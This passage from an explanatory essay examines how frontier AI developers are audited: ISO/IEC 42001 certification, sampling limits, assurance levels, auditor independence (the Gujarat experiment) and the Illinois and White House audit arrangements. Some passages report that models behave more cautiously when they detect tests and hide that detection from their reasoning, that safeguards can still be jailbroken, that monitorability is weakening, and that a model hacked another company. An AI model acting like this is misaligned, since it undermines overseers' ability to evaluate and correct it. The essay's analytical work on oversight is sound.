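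The auditors recommend whether to grant the certificate, and someone else at the certification body decides. The body must first verify that the company has corrected any major nonconformity. If the body can't verify this within six months of the end of stage 2, it must repeat stage 2. For a minor nonconformity, the company needs only an acceptable plan to correct it, so it can receive its certificate while several minor problems remain.

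After certification, auditors carry out a surveillance audit at least once in each calendar year without a renewal audit, the first within twelve months of the certification decision. These audits always cover internal audits, management reviews, complaints, changes and earlier nonconformities, but they need not cover the whole system. Sigman describes a shortened review that concentrates on clauses 8 to 10 of ISO/IEC 42001, which deal with operation, evaluation and improvement, and on a sample of the Annex A controls. In the third year, before the certificate expires, auditors examine the whole system again. The certification body can't renew the certificate until every major nonconformity is corrected.

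Many of the additions in ISO/IEC 42006 concern what auditors know. Each auditor needs university-level education or training, at least four years' experience in information technology or data protection, at least one year's experience related to AI, 24 hours of audit training, and practice in earlier management-system audits. The team as a whole must understand risk and impact assessment, data quality, bias, and the kind of AI the client works on. It must also be able to trace signs of a serious incident to the responsible part of the management system.

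This seems a reasonable bar for auditing a company that uses a hiring tool. It looks low for a frontier developer, because auditors aren't specifically required to have experience testing models for dangerous capabilities. The certification body may add a technical expert to the team, but the expert may only advise, not audit. During a transition period that ends in 2027, a lead auditor may count three information-security audits in place of three AI audits.

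### What each kind of evidence proves

ISO/IEC 17021-1 lists three ways of gathering information: interviews, observation, and review of documents and records. Auditors may also use others. The table below applies six kinds of evidence to the weapons trial, in rough order of strength, and the two strongest are not on the standard's list.

| Evidence | What it can prove about the trial | What it leaves open |
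|---|---|---|
| Written policy | The company has committed itself to a trial before each release | Whether anyone ran one |
| Interview | Staff can describe the trial and know who decides | Whether their account is accurate |
| Record | Somebody wrote down the scores and the decision | Whether the record is complete and honest |
| Observation | Staff followed the procedure while the auditor watched | What they do at other times |
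| Repeating the control | The auditor scored the same plans again and reached the same result | Whether the trial measures the danger |
| Independent test | The model gave little help in a trial the company did not design | Abilities that these testers failed to draw out |

The order is only rough, because a year of good records covers every release and an observation covers just one afternoon. Records also differ in quality. An automatic log of access to the model weights is better evidence than a form an employee filled in the week before the audit.

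Interviews prove little on their own, but they help an auditor find other evidence. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who told Krywko that he had audited about 30 AI companies, argues that an auditor with a million documents is no better off than one with none, and that auditors mainly need access to people. For example, if a researcher mentions that the team abandoned its first trial halfway through, the auditor knows to ask for the file on that trial.

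The evidence that is easiest to collect is the least useful for detecting box-ticking. The kitchen whose cook faithfully recorded nine degrees could have passed on every kind of evidence in the table except an independent test, because even rereading the fridge thermometer would only have confirmed the log. An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor may run an independent test on a model but doesn't have to.

### Design, operation and degrees of assurance

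SOC 2 reports, which accountants write on many software companies, show most clearly the difference between a control that is well designed and one that works. Each report is an attestation, an accountant's signed opinion, rather than a certificate. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date. A Type 2 report also covers operating effectiveness, meaning whether the controls worked throughout a period, often six or twelve months.

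Suppose a developer requires two people to approve anyone's access to its model weights. For a Type 1 report dated 30 June, the accountant would check that the rule exists and suits its purpose, and that the company has put it into practice. For a Type 2 report covering January to June, the accountant would also check for both approvals in a sample of the people who gained access in those months. If two people in the sample had only one approval, the report would list those cases as exceptions. A customer who reads the report can judge how much the exceptions matter, whereas an ISO certificate doesn't list the auditors' findings.

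Stages 1 and 2 of an ISO audit resemble this division, but an ISO certificate does not specify a past period during which the controls worked. The AIQI Consortium advises that a new organisation may be able to get certified before its business is fully operational, as long as it can show that its procedures, policies and governance are in place. An auditor has hardly any operations to sample at such a company.

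Sigman notes that SOC 2 has no specific requirements for AI governance, although a company can add AI controls to the examination. Operating effectiveness is also narrower than it sounds. If a company's stated control is to run every request through a filter, and the filter runs without interruption for six months, the control has operated effectively even if a determined user could get around it.

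Auditors also distinguish between limited and reasonable assurance. With limited assurance, the auditor does less work and typically reports that nothing came to light to suggest a claim is wrong. With reasonable assurance, the auditor gathers enough evidence to state that the claim is right in all important respects. SOC 2 examinations give reasonable assurance. Neither term stands for a fixed probability, and even with reasonable assurance the auditor can still be wrong, partly because auditors look at samples.

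### How much a clean sample proves

ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires auditors to obtain information by "appropriate sampling", but that clause gives no sample size. At the closing meeting, auditors must tell the company that sampling makes their conclusions uncertain.

An auditor who checks a small sample of records can have a large chance of missing faults. If 5% of access approvals are faulty and the auditor picks 25 at random from a long list, the chance of finding no faults is 0.95^25, or about 28%. To bring that chance below 5%, the auditor needs a sample of n records where 0.95^n < 0.05. This means n must be greater than ln 0.05 / ln 0.95, or about 58.4, so the auditor needs at least 59 records.

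| Share of records that are faulty | Chance that a sample of 25 misses every fault | Sample needed to bring that chance below 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7% | 29 |
| 5% | 28% | 59 |
| 1% | 78% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 98% | 2,995 |

A sample of a given size is slightly more likely to catch a fault when the full list of records is short, because it covers a larger share of them. If 5 of 100 records are faulty, an auditor who checks 25 at random misses all 5 about 23% of the time.

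These figures should affect how a customer interprets a perfect audit. Help Net Security's *Microsoft’s Copilot trust test* reports that Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, went through its ISO/IEC 42001 audit in 2026 with no nonconformities and no suggested improvements, the second such result in a row. A well-run system would produce that result, but a system with some faults would also produce it fairly often if the auditor took small samples.

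The 28% figure is valid only if the auditor chooses the 25 records at random and recognises any fault in them. It doesn't apply when the company chooses the records.

Random sampling is also unsuited to rare but important events. If a developer releases twelve models during a certification cycle and mishandles one, an auditor who examines three releases at random will miss the bad one 75% of the time. The auditor would do better to request a list of every trial in which a model crossed a threshold and examine the developer's response to each. The auditor would then need another source, such as computing records or interviews, to check that the list is complete.

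The same mathematics applies to tests of a model. Suppose testers send 300 dangerous requests and the model refuses them all. At 95% confidence, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 1%, the value of p that solves (1 − p)^300 = 0.05. When there are no failures, this upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of tests. If the public sends the model 100,000 such requests in a year, a 1% failure rate would mean 1,000 dangerous answers.

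Even that bound holds only if the 300 tests are independent and resemble the requests the model will receive. Three hundred rewordings of one question are closer to a single test. And an attacker keeps changing requests until one works, rather than drawing them at random.

### Moving targets and unequal testers

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* that an accurate conclusion about an AI system may become misleading within days or weeks, as the developer adjusts the model or the software around it and users change their behaviour. They recommend that auditors state the assumptions behind each finding and that a finding lapse automatically when an important assumption no longer holds.

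A test result also depends on who did the testing and for how long. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, published in December 2025, the safeguards of every system the institute tested could still be bypassed. But the time its experts needed to find a "universal jailbreak", a general method of getting round a model's rules, rose about 40-fold between generations of models, from minutes to several hours. An auditor who stopped after an hour might have reported that the newer model's safeguards held. Such a finding means little unless the auditor also reports the testers' skills, their access to the model and how long they spent.

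Models may also detect that they are being tested. If they then behave more carefully, a good result is weaker evidence of how they will behave in ordinary use.

Some direct evidence shows that models adjust to their audience. In August 2026, researchers at Transluce, a non-profit AI laboratory, gave frontier models the same tasks while varying who the user appeared to be. Krywko reports that the effects were small on average, but the models tended to answer AI company employees more cautiously, with longer and more critical reasoning. Auditors are more like those employees than like ordinary customers.

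Older models sometimes revealed in their written reasoning that they had recognised the user. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, says this is no longer visible in newer models. So an auditor can't treat a reasoning log with no mention of a test as proof that the model didn't suspect one.

Developers use such logs for more than audits. They commonly have one AI system monitor another's actions and reasoning because they cannot yet guarantee that these systems will always behave as intended, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI had earlier examined how this kind of oversight could deteriorate in *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, which draws on 25 expert interviews. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) have since tracked the properties that make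 models possible to monitor and found many of them weakening, some faster than they had expected. A monitoring control could therefore run every day and pass a Type 2 examination while catching less and less.

Chiodo wants auditors to sample a model's behaviour when it does not detect that it is being observed. Steinhardt objects that reviewing random conversations won't reveal new problems before they happen. Ordinary conversations show how the model behaves when there are fewer signs of a test, but hardly any of them involve weapons, so an auditor still needs tests to see how the model would behave in those that do.

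### Grading an audit by its depth

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels because a three-week test and a two-year inspection can both be called an "audit". The group includes staff of several organisations that evaluate AI systems, so some members could benefit from demand for deeper audits. The group describes its cost estimates as very uncertain.

| Level | Time and cost | Access | Can detect | Cannot detect |
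|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Several versions of one system; a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Gaps between documents and practice; concealment |
| 2: moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Partial access to model internals; decision records; staff in several departments | Negligence; selective reporting of good results | Problems in areas not sampled; sophisticated fraud |
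| 3: high | Years; several million dollars a year | All models, staff and relevant communications | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself |
| 4: very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion |

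At level 1, auditors test the system themselves but take most of what the company tells them on trust. A typical conclusion, in the form used for limited assurance, is that they found no evidence in three weeks of testing that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At level 2, auditors repeat a sample of the company's own evaluations, compare its release records with what staff say happened, and check that the model they tested is the one on sale. For the invented company, a level 2 audit could establish whether the 3-point gain in the second trial was genuine or just the best of several attempts.

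In January 2026 the group considered level 1 achievable and expected level 2 to be achievable by mid-year if companies invested in it. The top two levels were not yet feasible. The group recommends level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers.

An ISO/IEC 42001 audit doesn't fit neatly on this scale because the auditor learns how the organisation runs and may never test a model. A short level 1 engagement can take about as long, but its auditor tests one system thoroughly enough to find obvious dangers and learns little about the rest of the company. A customer with only one of the two reports should not assume that it covers the other's subject.

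Some accountants and AI testers have started to combine the two kinds of evidence. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes a joint offering from the AICPA, the American accountants' institute behind SOC 2, and AIUC, the company behind the AIUC-1 certification for AI agents. It pairs a SOC 2 examination of a company's controls with quarterly technical tests of how its agents behave. Desai calls this promising, though her firm sells AI assurance services and so has an interest in the market's growth.

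Quarterly retesting shortens the time during which an old result can mislead, but does not eliminate it. If a developer changes an agent at a random point between tests, the next test comes six or seven weeks later on average, and up to three months later. Under yearly surveillance, the average wait would be six months. For systems that change every few weeks, Brundage and colleagues would add reviews after each major release or serious incident, with automatic monitoring in between. The periodic audits would then examine things that change slowly, such as governance.

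### Reading a real certificate

A certificate contains only a few facts. The certification body A-LIGN issued its *Certificate of Registration* (2025) to the software company Automation Anywhere for the period from 21 October 2025 to 21 October 2028. The certificate refers to version 1.2 of the company's statement of applicability, dated 4 June 2025, so a customer can ask for that version. It also states that it does not certify any of the company's products, processes or services, even those within the scope. ISO/IEC 42006 requires a similar notice that the certificate doesn't authorise the company to label its products.

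The most informative part of a certificate is usually its scope. Amazon Web Services (AWS) was the first major cloud provider to announce an accredited ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, in November 2024. According to AWS, the certificate covered four services: Amazon Bedrock, which gives customers access to AI models; Amazon Q Business, a workplace assistant; Textract, which reads text from documents; and Transcribe, which turns speech into text. A year later, AWS completed its first surveillance audit with no findings.

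This shows that an accredited certification body judged AWS's management system for those four services to meet the standard, and that it found no nonconformity in what it examined the following year. That judgement doesn't extend to Amazon's other AI products, and it may not cover the teams that train Amazon's own models. It also doesn't show that any particular model available through Bedrock passed a test for dangerous capabilities. Many of those models come from other companies, whose release decisions AWS does not control. AWS's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023* explains that an organisation does not become certified by using AWS services.

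A certificate's scope can leave a safety question open. When OpenAI announced its ISO/IEC 27001 certificate for information security, the certificate covered its API (the connection through which other software uses its models), ChatGPT Enterprise and ChatGPT Edu. For someone worried about the theft of model weights, that list doesn't establish whether the audit covered the systems on which OpenAI trains and stores models before release.

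OpenAI's later and fuller table, *Product compliance status* (July 2026), shows which of eight enterprise products and programmes are in scope for SOC 2 Type 2, ISO/IEC 27001 and the privacy standard ISO/IEC 27701. It helps buyers who want to protect company data. But all three audits concern security and privacy, so a tick is not evidence that anyone tested whether a model would help with weapons.

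Anthropic holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate from Schellman. Anthropic (2025) announced it in January 2025 as independent validation of its framework for identifying, assessing and reducing AI risks, and listed "rigorous testing and monitoring" among the key elements. Like the invented company's certificate, it can support a claim about the testing process but not about how any one model performed. The announcement, like AWS's, came before ISO published the extra requirements for AI auditors in July 2025.

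The Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) gives a date for Anthropic's certificate and describes the standard in general terms, but does not state the certificate's scope. An Anthropic help page lists the certificate among the credentials for the company's commercial products, such as Claude for Work and the API, and sends users of its consumer products to a separate page. Neither page makes clear whether the scope includes the decisions that matter most under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, such as whether a new model has crossed a capability threshold. To find out, a customer would have to open the certificate in Anthropic's online trust centre and, if its scope statement is only a line or two long, also ask for the statement of applicability.

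## Who audits, who pays, and how independence is protected

A company that wants an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate chooses its own certification body and pays the fee. SOC 2 reports work the same way, and so do financial audits, many credit ratings and many inspections of clothing factories. An auditor who hopes for next year's contract has a reason not to upset the client. This is a conflict of interest even if the auditor stays impartial, because readers of the report can't know that.

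### When leniency pays

An auditor can have a strong financial incentive to be lenient, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose an auditor expects $3 million in future fees from a developer, and a critical report would raise the chance of losing that client by 30 percentage points. The expected cost of the critical report is then $900,000. If a lenient report has a 2% chance of being exposed, and the scandal would cost the auditor $20 million, its expected cost is $400,000, or $500,000 less than that of the critical report.

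Supporters of outside audits often rely on the fear of scandal to deter poor auditing. *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, an article from the advocacy group Transparency Coalition, cites Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's accounts and collapsed as a result. Enron's bankruptcy exposed its accounts, but a weak test of a dangerous AI capability may never be discovered, and so never cause a scandal, if nobody misuses the model.

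Credit ratings offer some evidence that fees influence judgement. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The agencies' ratings differed more when the company-paid agency had more business at stake.

### The Gujarat experiment

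Duflo and her colleagues tested what happens when a company loses control over its auditor. Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required many of its more polluting plants to submit a yearly audit. An audit firm visits each plant in three seasons, measures pollutants in the air and wastewater, and reports to the plant and the state's pollution regulator.

Under the old rules, each plant chose and paid the firm that audited it. The rules otherwise looked strict. Audit teams needed technical degrees and had to renew their certification every two years. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row. The regulator could strike off a firm for inaccurate reports.

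Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees per audit, or roughly $480. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees. Auditors and plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees. At those prices, auditors often skipped measurements.

The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly assigned 233 of them to a new system for the 2009 and 2010 audits, and the other 240 kept the old one. The new system made four changes:

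- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning the plants. Half of these visits took place within ten days of the audit.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

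With a 20% check, if the colleges chose plants independently, an auditor who invented readings at ten plants would have had about an 11% chance (0.8^10) of escaping every check.

Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also took readings at plants under the old system, without warning the auditors that they might. The table compares these readings with the auditors' reports. "Dust" means suspended particles from boiler chimneys, and "just below the limit" means between 75% and 100% of the limit.

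| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings of all pollutants that auditors falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | about 5% |
| Dust readings just below the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Dust readings just below the limit, according to the colleges | 19% | 14% |

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the dust limit, while the colleges found that 59% did. The cluster of reports just below the limit suggests auditors chose numbers that would not attract attention. The new system reduced this clustering but did not end it.

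Audit firms reported more truthfully when the plants could no longer choose or pay them, so the improvement did not come simply from replacing worse auditors with better ones. In the second year, 15 firms worked under both systems at once. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm with itself over the two years and found that it was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit at plants in the new system.

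About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system. Water pollution fell by 0.30 standard deviations, while the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly rose, because most of the cuts came from the dirtiest plants, for which the regulator reserved its harshest penalties.

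The average fall in pollution partly reflects a few very dirty plants under the old system. Capping the top 1% of readings reduces the effect from 0.21 to 0.11 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues argue that the high readings are genuine because those plants had records of violations and other samples from them were also bad.

The experiment tested the four changes together, so it can't show how much each one contributed. The pollution that auditors reported jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped, but all the plants in the new system got the bonus at the same time. The results also come from one state over two years, and plants there had reason to fear the regulator. In the year before the study, it had cut off water or electricity to about 10% of them.

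Two technicians with the same equipment can also measure the same chimney within days of each other. Before an AI regulator could arrange a similar comparison, it would need an agreed instrument for measuring a dangerous capability.

Gujarat later changed its audit scheme to reduce the conflict of interest, according to Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025). India's 2025 national rules adopt only part of that reform. Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance* explains that the rules assign auditors at random and bar them from projects to which they have personal, financial or professional ties. But Mongabay India notes that the rules do not mention the conflict that payment can create.

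### What makes factory auditors report fewer violations

Clothing and electronics brands pay close attention to audits because an accident at a supplier can damage their names. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, studied nearly 17,000 audits that one large firm carried out at almost 6,000 suppliers in 66 countries. The auditors were checking working conditions against codes of conduct that the brands had imposed. They reported fewer violations when:

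- the supplier paid for the audit instead of the brand;
- the team included someone who had audited the same supplier before;
- the team had less experience or less training;
- the team was all male.

The study covers far more places than the one in Gujarat, but it is weaker evidence that who pays affects what auditors report. Nobody assigned the auditors at random, and no second team checked their work. A factory that pays for its own audit may differ from one whose customer pays, so fewer reported violations could sometimes mean there were fewer to find.

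The finding about returning auditors matters most for AI. Short and colleagues suggest that auditors who return to a site recheck what they noticed last time, and that they may grow close to its managers. So although auditing experience seems to help, repeatedly auditing the same client may make audits less effective. Few people understand frontier models well enough to audit them, and few companies build them, so the same experts are likely to return to the same companies.

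Clients can press auditors to leave findings out of a report, and a customer who later reads it would have no way of knowing. Auditors told Human Rights Watch that clients had asked them to delete findings, or to pass on the more serious ones orally or in separate emails.

### Ali Enterprises

On 11 September 2012, a fire at the Ali Enterprises clothing factory in Karachi killed more than 250 workers. Weeks earlier, the Italian firm RINA had certified the factory to SA8000, a standard for working conditions, after a local subcontractor inspected it. Locked emergency exits and barred windows, both clear violations of the standard, trapped some of the workers. Short and colleagues cite the fire as a failure of monitoring.

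In 2020, a Pakistani court convicted two men of starting the fire deliberately. The arson does not explain why so many people could not get out. A German court had dismissed a claim against KiK, the factory's main customer, in January 2019 because the families had filed it too late.

Neither judgment establishes why the inspectors missed the exits. Someone may have unlocked them for the visit, or the inspectors may have looked carelessly. In either case, an unannounced visit by a second team would have had a good chance of finding the problem, as the repeat measurements did in Gujarat.

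### PIP breast implants

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French manufacturer, filled many of its breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel. About 300,000 women worldwide received its implants. EU law required PIP to hire a notified body, a private firm that a government has authorised to check medical devices. PIP chose TÜV Rheinland, a German company.

The EU's Court of Justice recorded in its judgment on the case that TÜV Rheinland had announced all eight of its visits to PIP over about a decade, and had never examined the business records or ordered an inspection of the implants. French health inspectors uncovered the fraud in March 2010, and PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, received a four-year prison sentence in 2013. TÜV Rheinland maintains that PIP deceived it.

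A German patient sued TÜV Rheinland, and Germany's highest civil court asked the Court of Justice what duties notified bodies had. On 16 February 2017, the Court of Justice held that they had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records, and had to take all the necessary steps only once they had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements. Whether patients could claim damages depended on national law. In June 2017, the German court rejected the patient's claim.

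A French commercial court in Toulon held TÜV Rheinland liable in 2013, an appeal court cleared it in 2015, and France's highest court reopened the case in 2018. In May 2021, the Paris Court of Appeal found the company negligent.

Comparing how much approved gel PIP bought with how many implants it made could have exposed the fraud, but European rules did not clearly require anyone to do this. The EU has since tightened its rules, and its 2017 regulation on medical devices requires notified bodies to make an unannounced visit at least once every five years. Legislators writing AI rules face the same choice about which checks to make compulsory, because an auditor under pressure to keep costs down may do only those.

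### The audit clause in Illinois

Section 10(d) of the Illinois General Assembly's AI safety bill requires a large frontier developer to hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after the company first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later. The auditor checks compliance with Section 10, which covers the developer's framework, its transparency reports and the truth of its statements about risk.

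To protect the auditor's independence, the clause bars either party from having a financial interest in the other and bars the developer from tying the fee, or its amount, to the result. In the invented example at the start of this section, these rules would prevent an outright bonus for a clean report. But the auditor would still expect to lose $900,000 by being critical, because the developer could hire someone else next year.

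The Act does not define "financial interest". Shares in the developer would surely count, but it is less clear whether an auditor could also sell consulting services to the developer. Short and colleagues cite research showing that auditors are more lenient when they have lucrative chances to sell other services to the firms they inspect. American law restricts the sale of such services by financial auditors to the public companies they audit.

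The auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" and have experience employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in frontier model safety. An accounting firm could meet the second condition by bringing in specialists. Frontier AI doesn't yet have agreed auditing standards like those long established in accounting, so the auditor and the developer will have a lot of freedom to decide what the audit involves.

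The auditor may see everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including the full text of documents that the developer has published with redactions. But the developer may require the auditor to read material on its premises, and may restrict note-taking and copying. These limits make sense for instructions that could help someone build a weapon, though they also make it harder for the auditor to check a calculation later or show a colleague the evidence for a disputed finding.

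The auditor's report must include:

- whether the developer has "substantially complied";
- any material deviations, with an explanation and recommendations;
- a detailed assessment of internal controls, including whether senior staff have enough authority;
- the people who worked on the audit, and any conflicts of interest they have;
- the methods and the kinds of information the auditor reviewed;
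- the lead auditor's signature.

"Substantially complied" leaves room for judgement. If a developer followed its framework for eleven releases but skipped the weapons trial for the twelfth, one auditor might call that substantial compliance and another might not. The separate duty to describe material deviations is more useful than the overall verdict because it lets readers judge the twelfth release for themselves.

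In Illinois, an auditor who recommends a new procedure one year may have to judge it the next. ISO's rules avoid this problem by barring auditors from suggesting remedies.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It may remove trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, and it must describe and justify what it removed as far as those concerns allow. The state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General also receive a redacted copy. A regulator relying on that copy might not see the passage that explains a deviation. The developer must keep the full report while it deploys the model and for five years afterwards.

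### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and NVIDIA signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's preferred term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical weapons.
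2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that someone fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

This resembles how banks divide responsibility, and it could fill a gap, since seven of the twelve frameworks SaferAI reviewed did not mention an internal audit function.

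The accord is much weaker on who the auditor should be. Desai, the head of the audit firm Schellman, objects that it doesn't define who qualifies, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. An evaluator could help design a developer's controls, agree to a narrow scope and then issue a favourable report. Desai would require auditors to disclose commercial relationships before they start, explain their methods and submit to independent quality review. Schellman sells accredited AI audits and has certified Anthropic, one of the signatories, so it could gain from rules that favour accredited firms, but Desai is right that the accord leaves these points undefined.

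At a meeting with the administration on 3 December, the companies agreed to form the internal team and "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" by 31 December 2026, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. That wording is looser than the accord's, under which the auditor assesses the company's controls. An auditor that also did the monitoring would be assessing its own work.

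The order of the deadlines is also awkward. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) gives 31 January 2027 as the deadline for minimum internal standards, so the companies will choose their auditors at least a month before those standards have to exist. The companies will also "aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee by the end of January. Stan notes that the pledges remain voluntary and that no date is set for the auditors to finish their work.

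The table compares these arrangements with both versions of the Gujarat system.

| | Gujarat, old system | Gujarat, new system | Illinois | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | Plant | Random draw | Developer | Developer |
| Who pays | Plant | Central pool | Developer | Developer |
| Who may audit | Teams that the regulator certifies | Teams that the regulator certifies | Firms with "demonstrated competence" | Undefined |
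| Limit on years with one client | Three in a row | New draw each year | None | Undefined |
| Repeat measurements | None required | 20% of readings | None required | None required |
| Who receives the report | Plant and regulator | Plant and regulator | Developer; public and state with redactions | Board committee |

In both AI arrangements, the audited company chooses and pays its auditor, as in the old Gujarat system, where auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. The Gujarat system also required state certification of auditors and limited how many consecutive years they could audit the same company, and Illinois lacks both safeguards. Illinois does require publication, so journalists and rival experts can criticise a poor method, but they would have to work from a redacted report, without the developer's internal records.

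The Gujarat figures show what can happen when companies choose and pay their auditors, but they can't be used to predict how often AI auditors will give in to their clients. Gujarat's audit firms competed so hard on price that many could not afford to do the work, whereas a frontier developer can easily pay for a proper audit.

### Licensing auditors

Supporters of licensing want a state to decide who is competent and to exclude auditors who fail. Three laws enacted in 2026 move in that direction, although none of them yet makes AI auditors pass a test of competence before they can work:

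| Law | What it requires |
|---|---|
| California SB 813 | A state agency brings together working groups to set standards and procedures for independent verification organisations |
| California AB 1405 | AI auditors must join a state register before they offer or conduct an audit |
| Virginia HB 797 | A legislative commission studies the licensing of AI auditors and recommends legislation |

State approval under California's SB 813 is voluntary and registration under AB 1405 begins in 2029, so the Transparency Coalition overstates the two laws when it says they create a licensing process. The public can use a register to see who the auditors are, but registration doesn't by itself show that they are any good. Virginia legislators could consider a licensing bill in early 2027. The Coalition advised on the Illinois bill and testified on the California ones, so it is partly describing its own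 work.

If the state can end an auditing firm's business by revoking its licence, getting caught would cost the lenient auditor in the example more than $20 million. Gujarat's regulator already had that power over auditors who filed false reports, but it rarely had evidence of a false report, and it hardly reviewed the audits because it believed they were very unreliable. A licensing agency would need its own way to check auditors' work, or the threat of losing a licence would have little effect.

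### Who sets the standards

Mascellino reports that the accord's signatories agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. These meetings could grow into an industry standards body. The companies know more than anyone about how their models fail, so they could probably write usable rules faster than a legislature.

However, their rules might also gain legal force. Illinois requires auditors to follow "generally accepted" standards and best practices but doesn't name any. If the signatories' rules become the accepted ones, the developers will have helped decide how strictly they are audited.

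American financial auditing offers another model. In 2002, after Enron's collapse, Congress put a private non-profit corporation in charge of overseeing public companies' auditors. It decides who may audit these companies, investigates auditors and sets fines. A similar body for AI could employ technical experts without being controlled by developers. This model would not remove the whole conflict of interest, because public companies still pay their auditors. Duflo and colleagues add that three former heads of the US financial regulator supported requiring companies to change auditors regularly, but Congress did not adopt the idea.

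### Cost and the shortage of auditors

Opponents of compulsory audits can point out that few people are able to do them. Bramwell (2026) writes in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* that the Illinois statute "describes a profession that does not exist". Under the statute, that profession has until 2028 to develop.

A shortage of auditors would make it hard to copy the Gujarat reform. The random draw there included 42 audit firms in the first year of the study and 34 in the second. If only three firms could audit a frontier developer, a draw would still stop the developer from choosing the most lenient, but each firm would soon return to the same clients. However, a firm with more work than it can handle has less reason to fear losing a client, so scarcity might make auditors bolder for a few years.

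Cost is a weaker objection to the Illinois law. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a basic audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, which is at most 0.12% of a year's revenue for a developer at the $500 million threshold. Even a $1 million audit would be 0.2%. The objection is stronger for smaller companies. Desai warns that oversight will have gaps across the market if they can't afford audits, and she wants requirements to match the risks.

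### The case for self-policing

At the accord's announcement, the vice president stressed that the Trump administration prefers working with AI companies to regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Trump argues that frontier models are very complex and that outsiders find it hard to "get into" them. He also praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing", according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, described the accord as a start.

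Speed is the best argument for this approach. If the companies meet their deadlines, all six will have hired an outside auditor a year before Illinois requires it. A voluntary arrangement is also easier to change when a method of testing stops working.

Nobody can enforce the accord. Trump called it "morally binding" but announced no penalty for a company that ignores it. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argues that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers will reduce the risks. Internal teams can find a problem without having the power to make managers act. Duball cites a New York Times report that OpenAI ignored security concerns its staff had raised months before one of its models hacked the AI company Hugging Face.

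An outside auditor might face the same difficulty. Duflo and colleagues expected plants to cut pollution only if the penalties following an honest report would cost more than the clean-up. Under the accord, the honest report goes to a committee of the company's own board. In Illinois, the Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation, which could be less than the profit from releasing a frontier model a week early.

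## How compliance turns into a formality

A company can reduce a requirement to a formality on purpose, because paperwork is cheaper than the work it describes, or drift into it without anyone deciding to. *Faking it or muddling through?* (Crilly, Zollo and Hansen, 2012) found both patterns among 17 multinational corporations, based on 359 interviews with people inside and outside them. Companies under identical pressure separated policy from practice in different ways and for different reasons.

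### When paperwork is the cheaper choice

Deliberate box-ticking is a gamble on not getting caught. Suppose a certificate is worth B to a company, implementing the controls costs R, and producing only the documents costs S. If the company produces only the documents, outsiders find out with probability q, and it then loses the value of the certificate plus L in fines and lost business. A company that implements the controls keeps its certificate.

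- Real implementation earns B − R.
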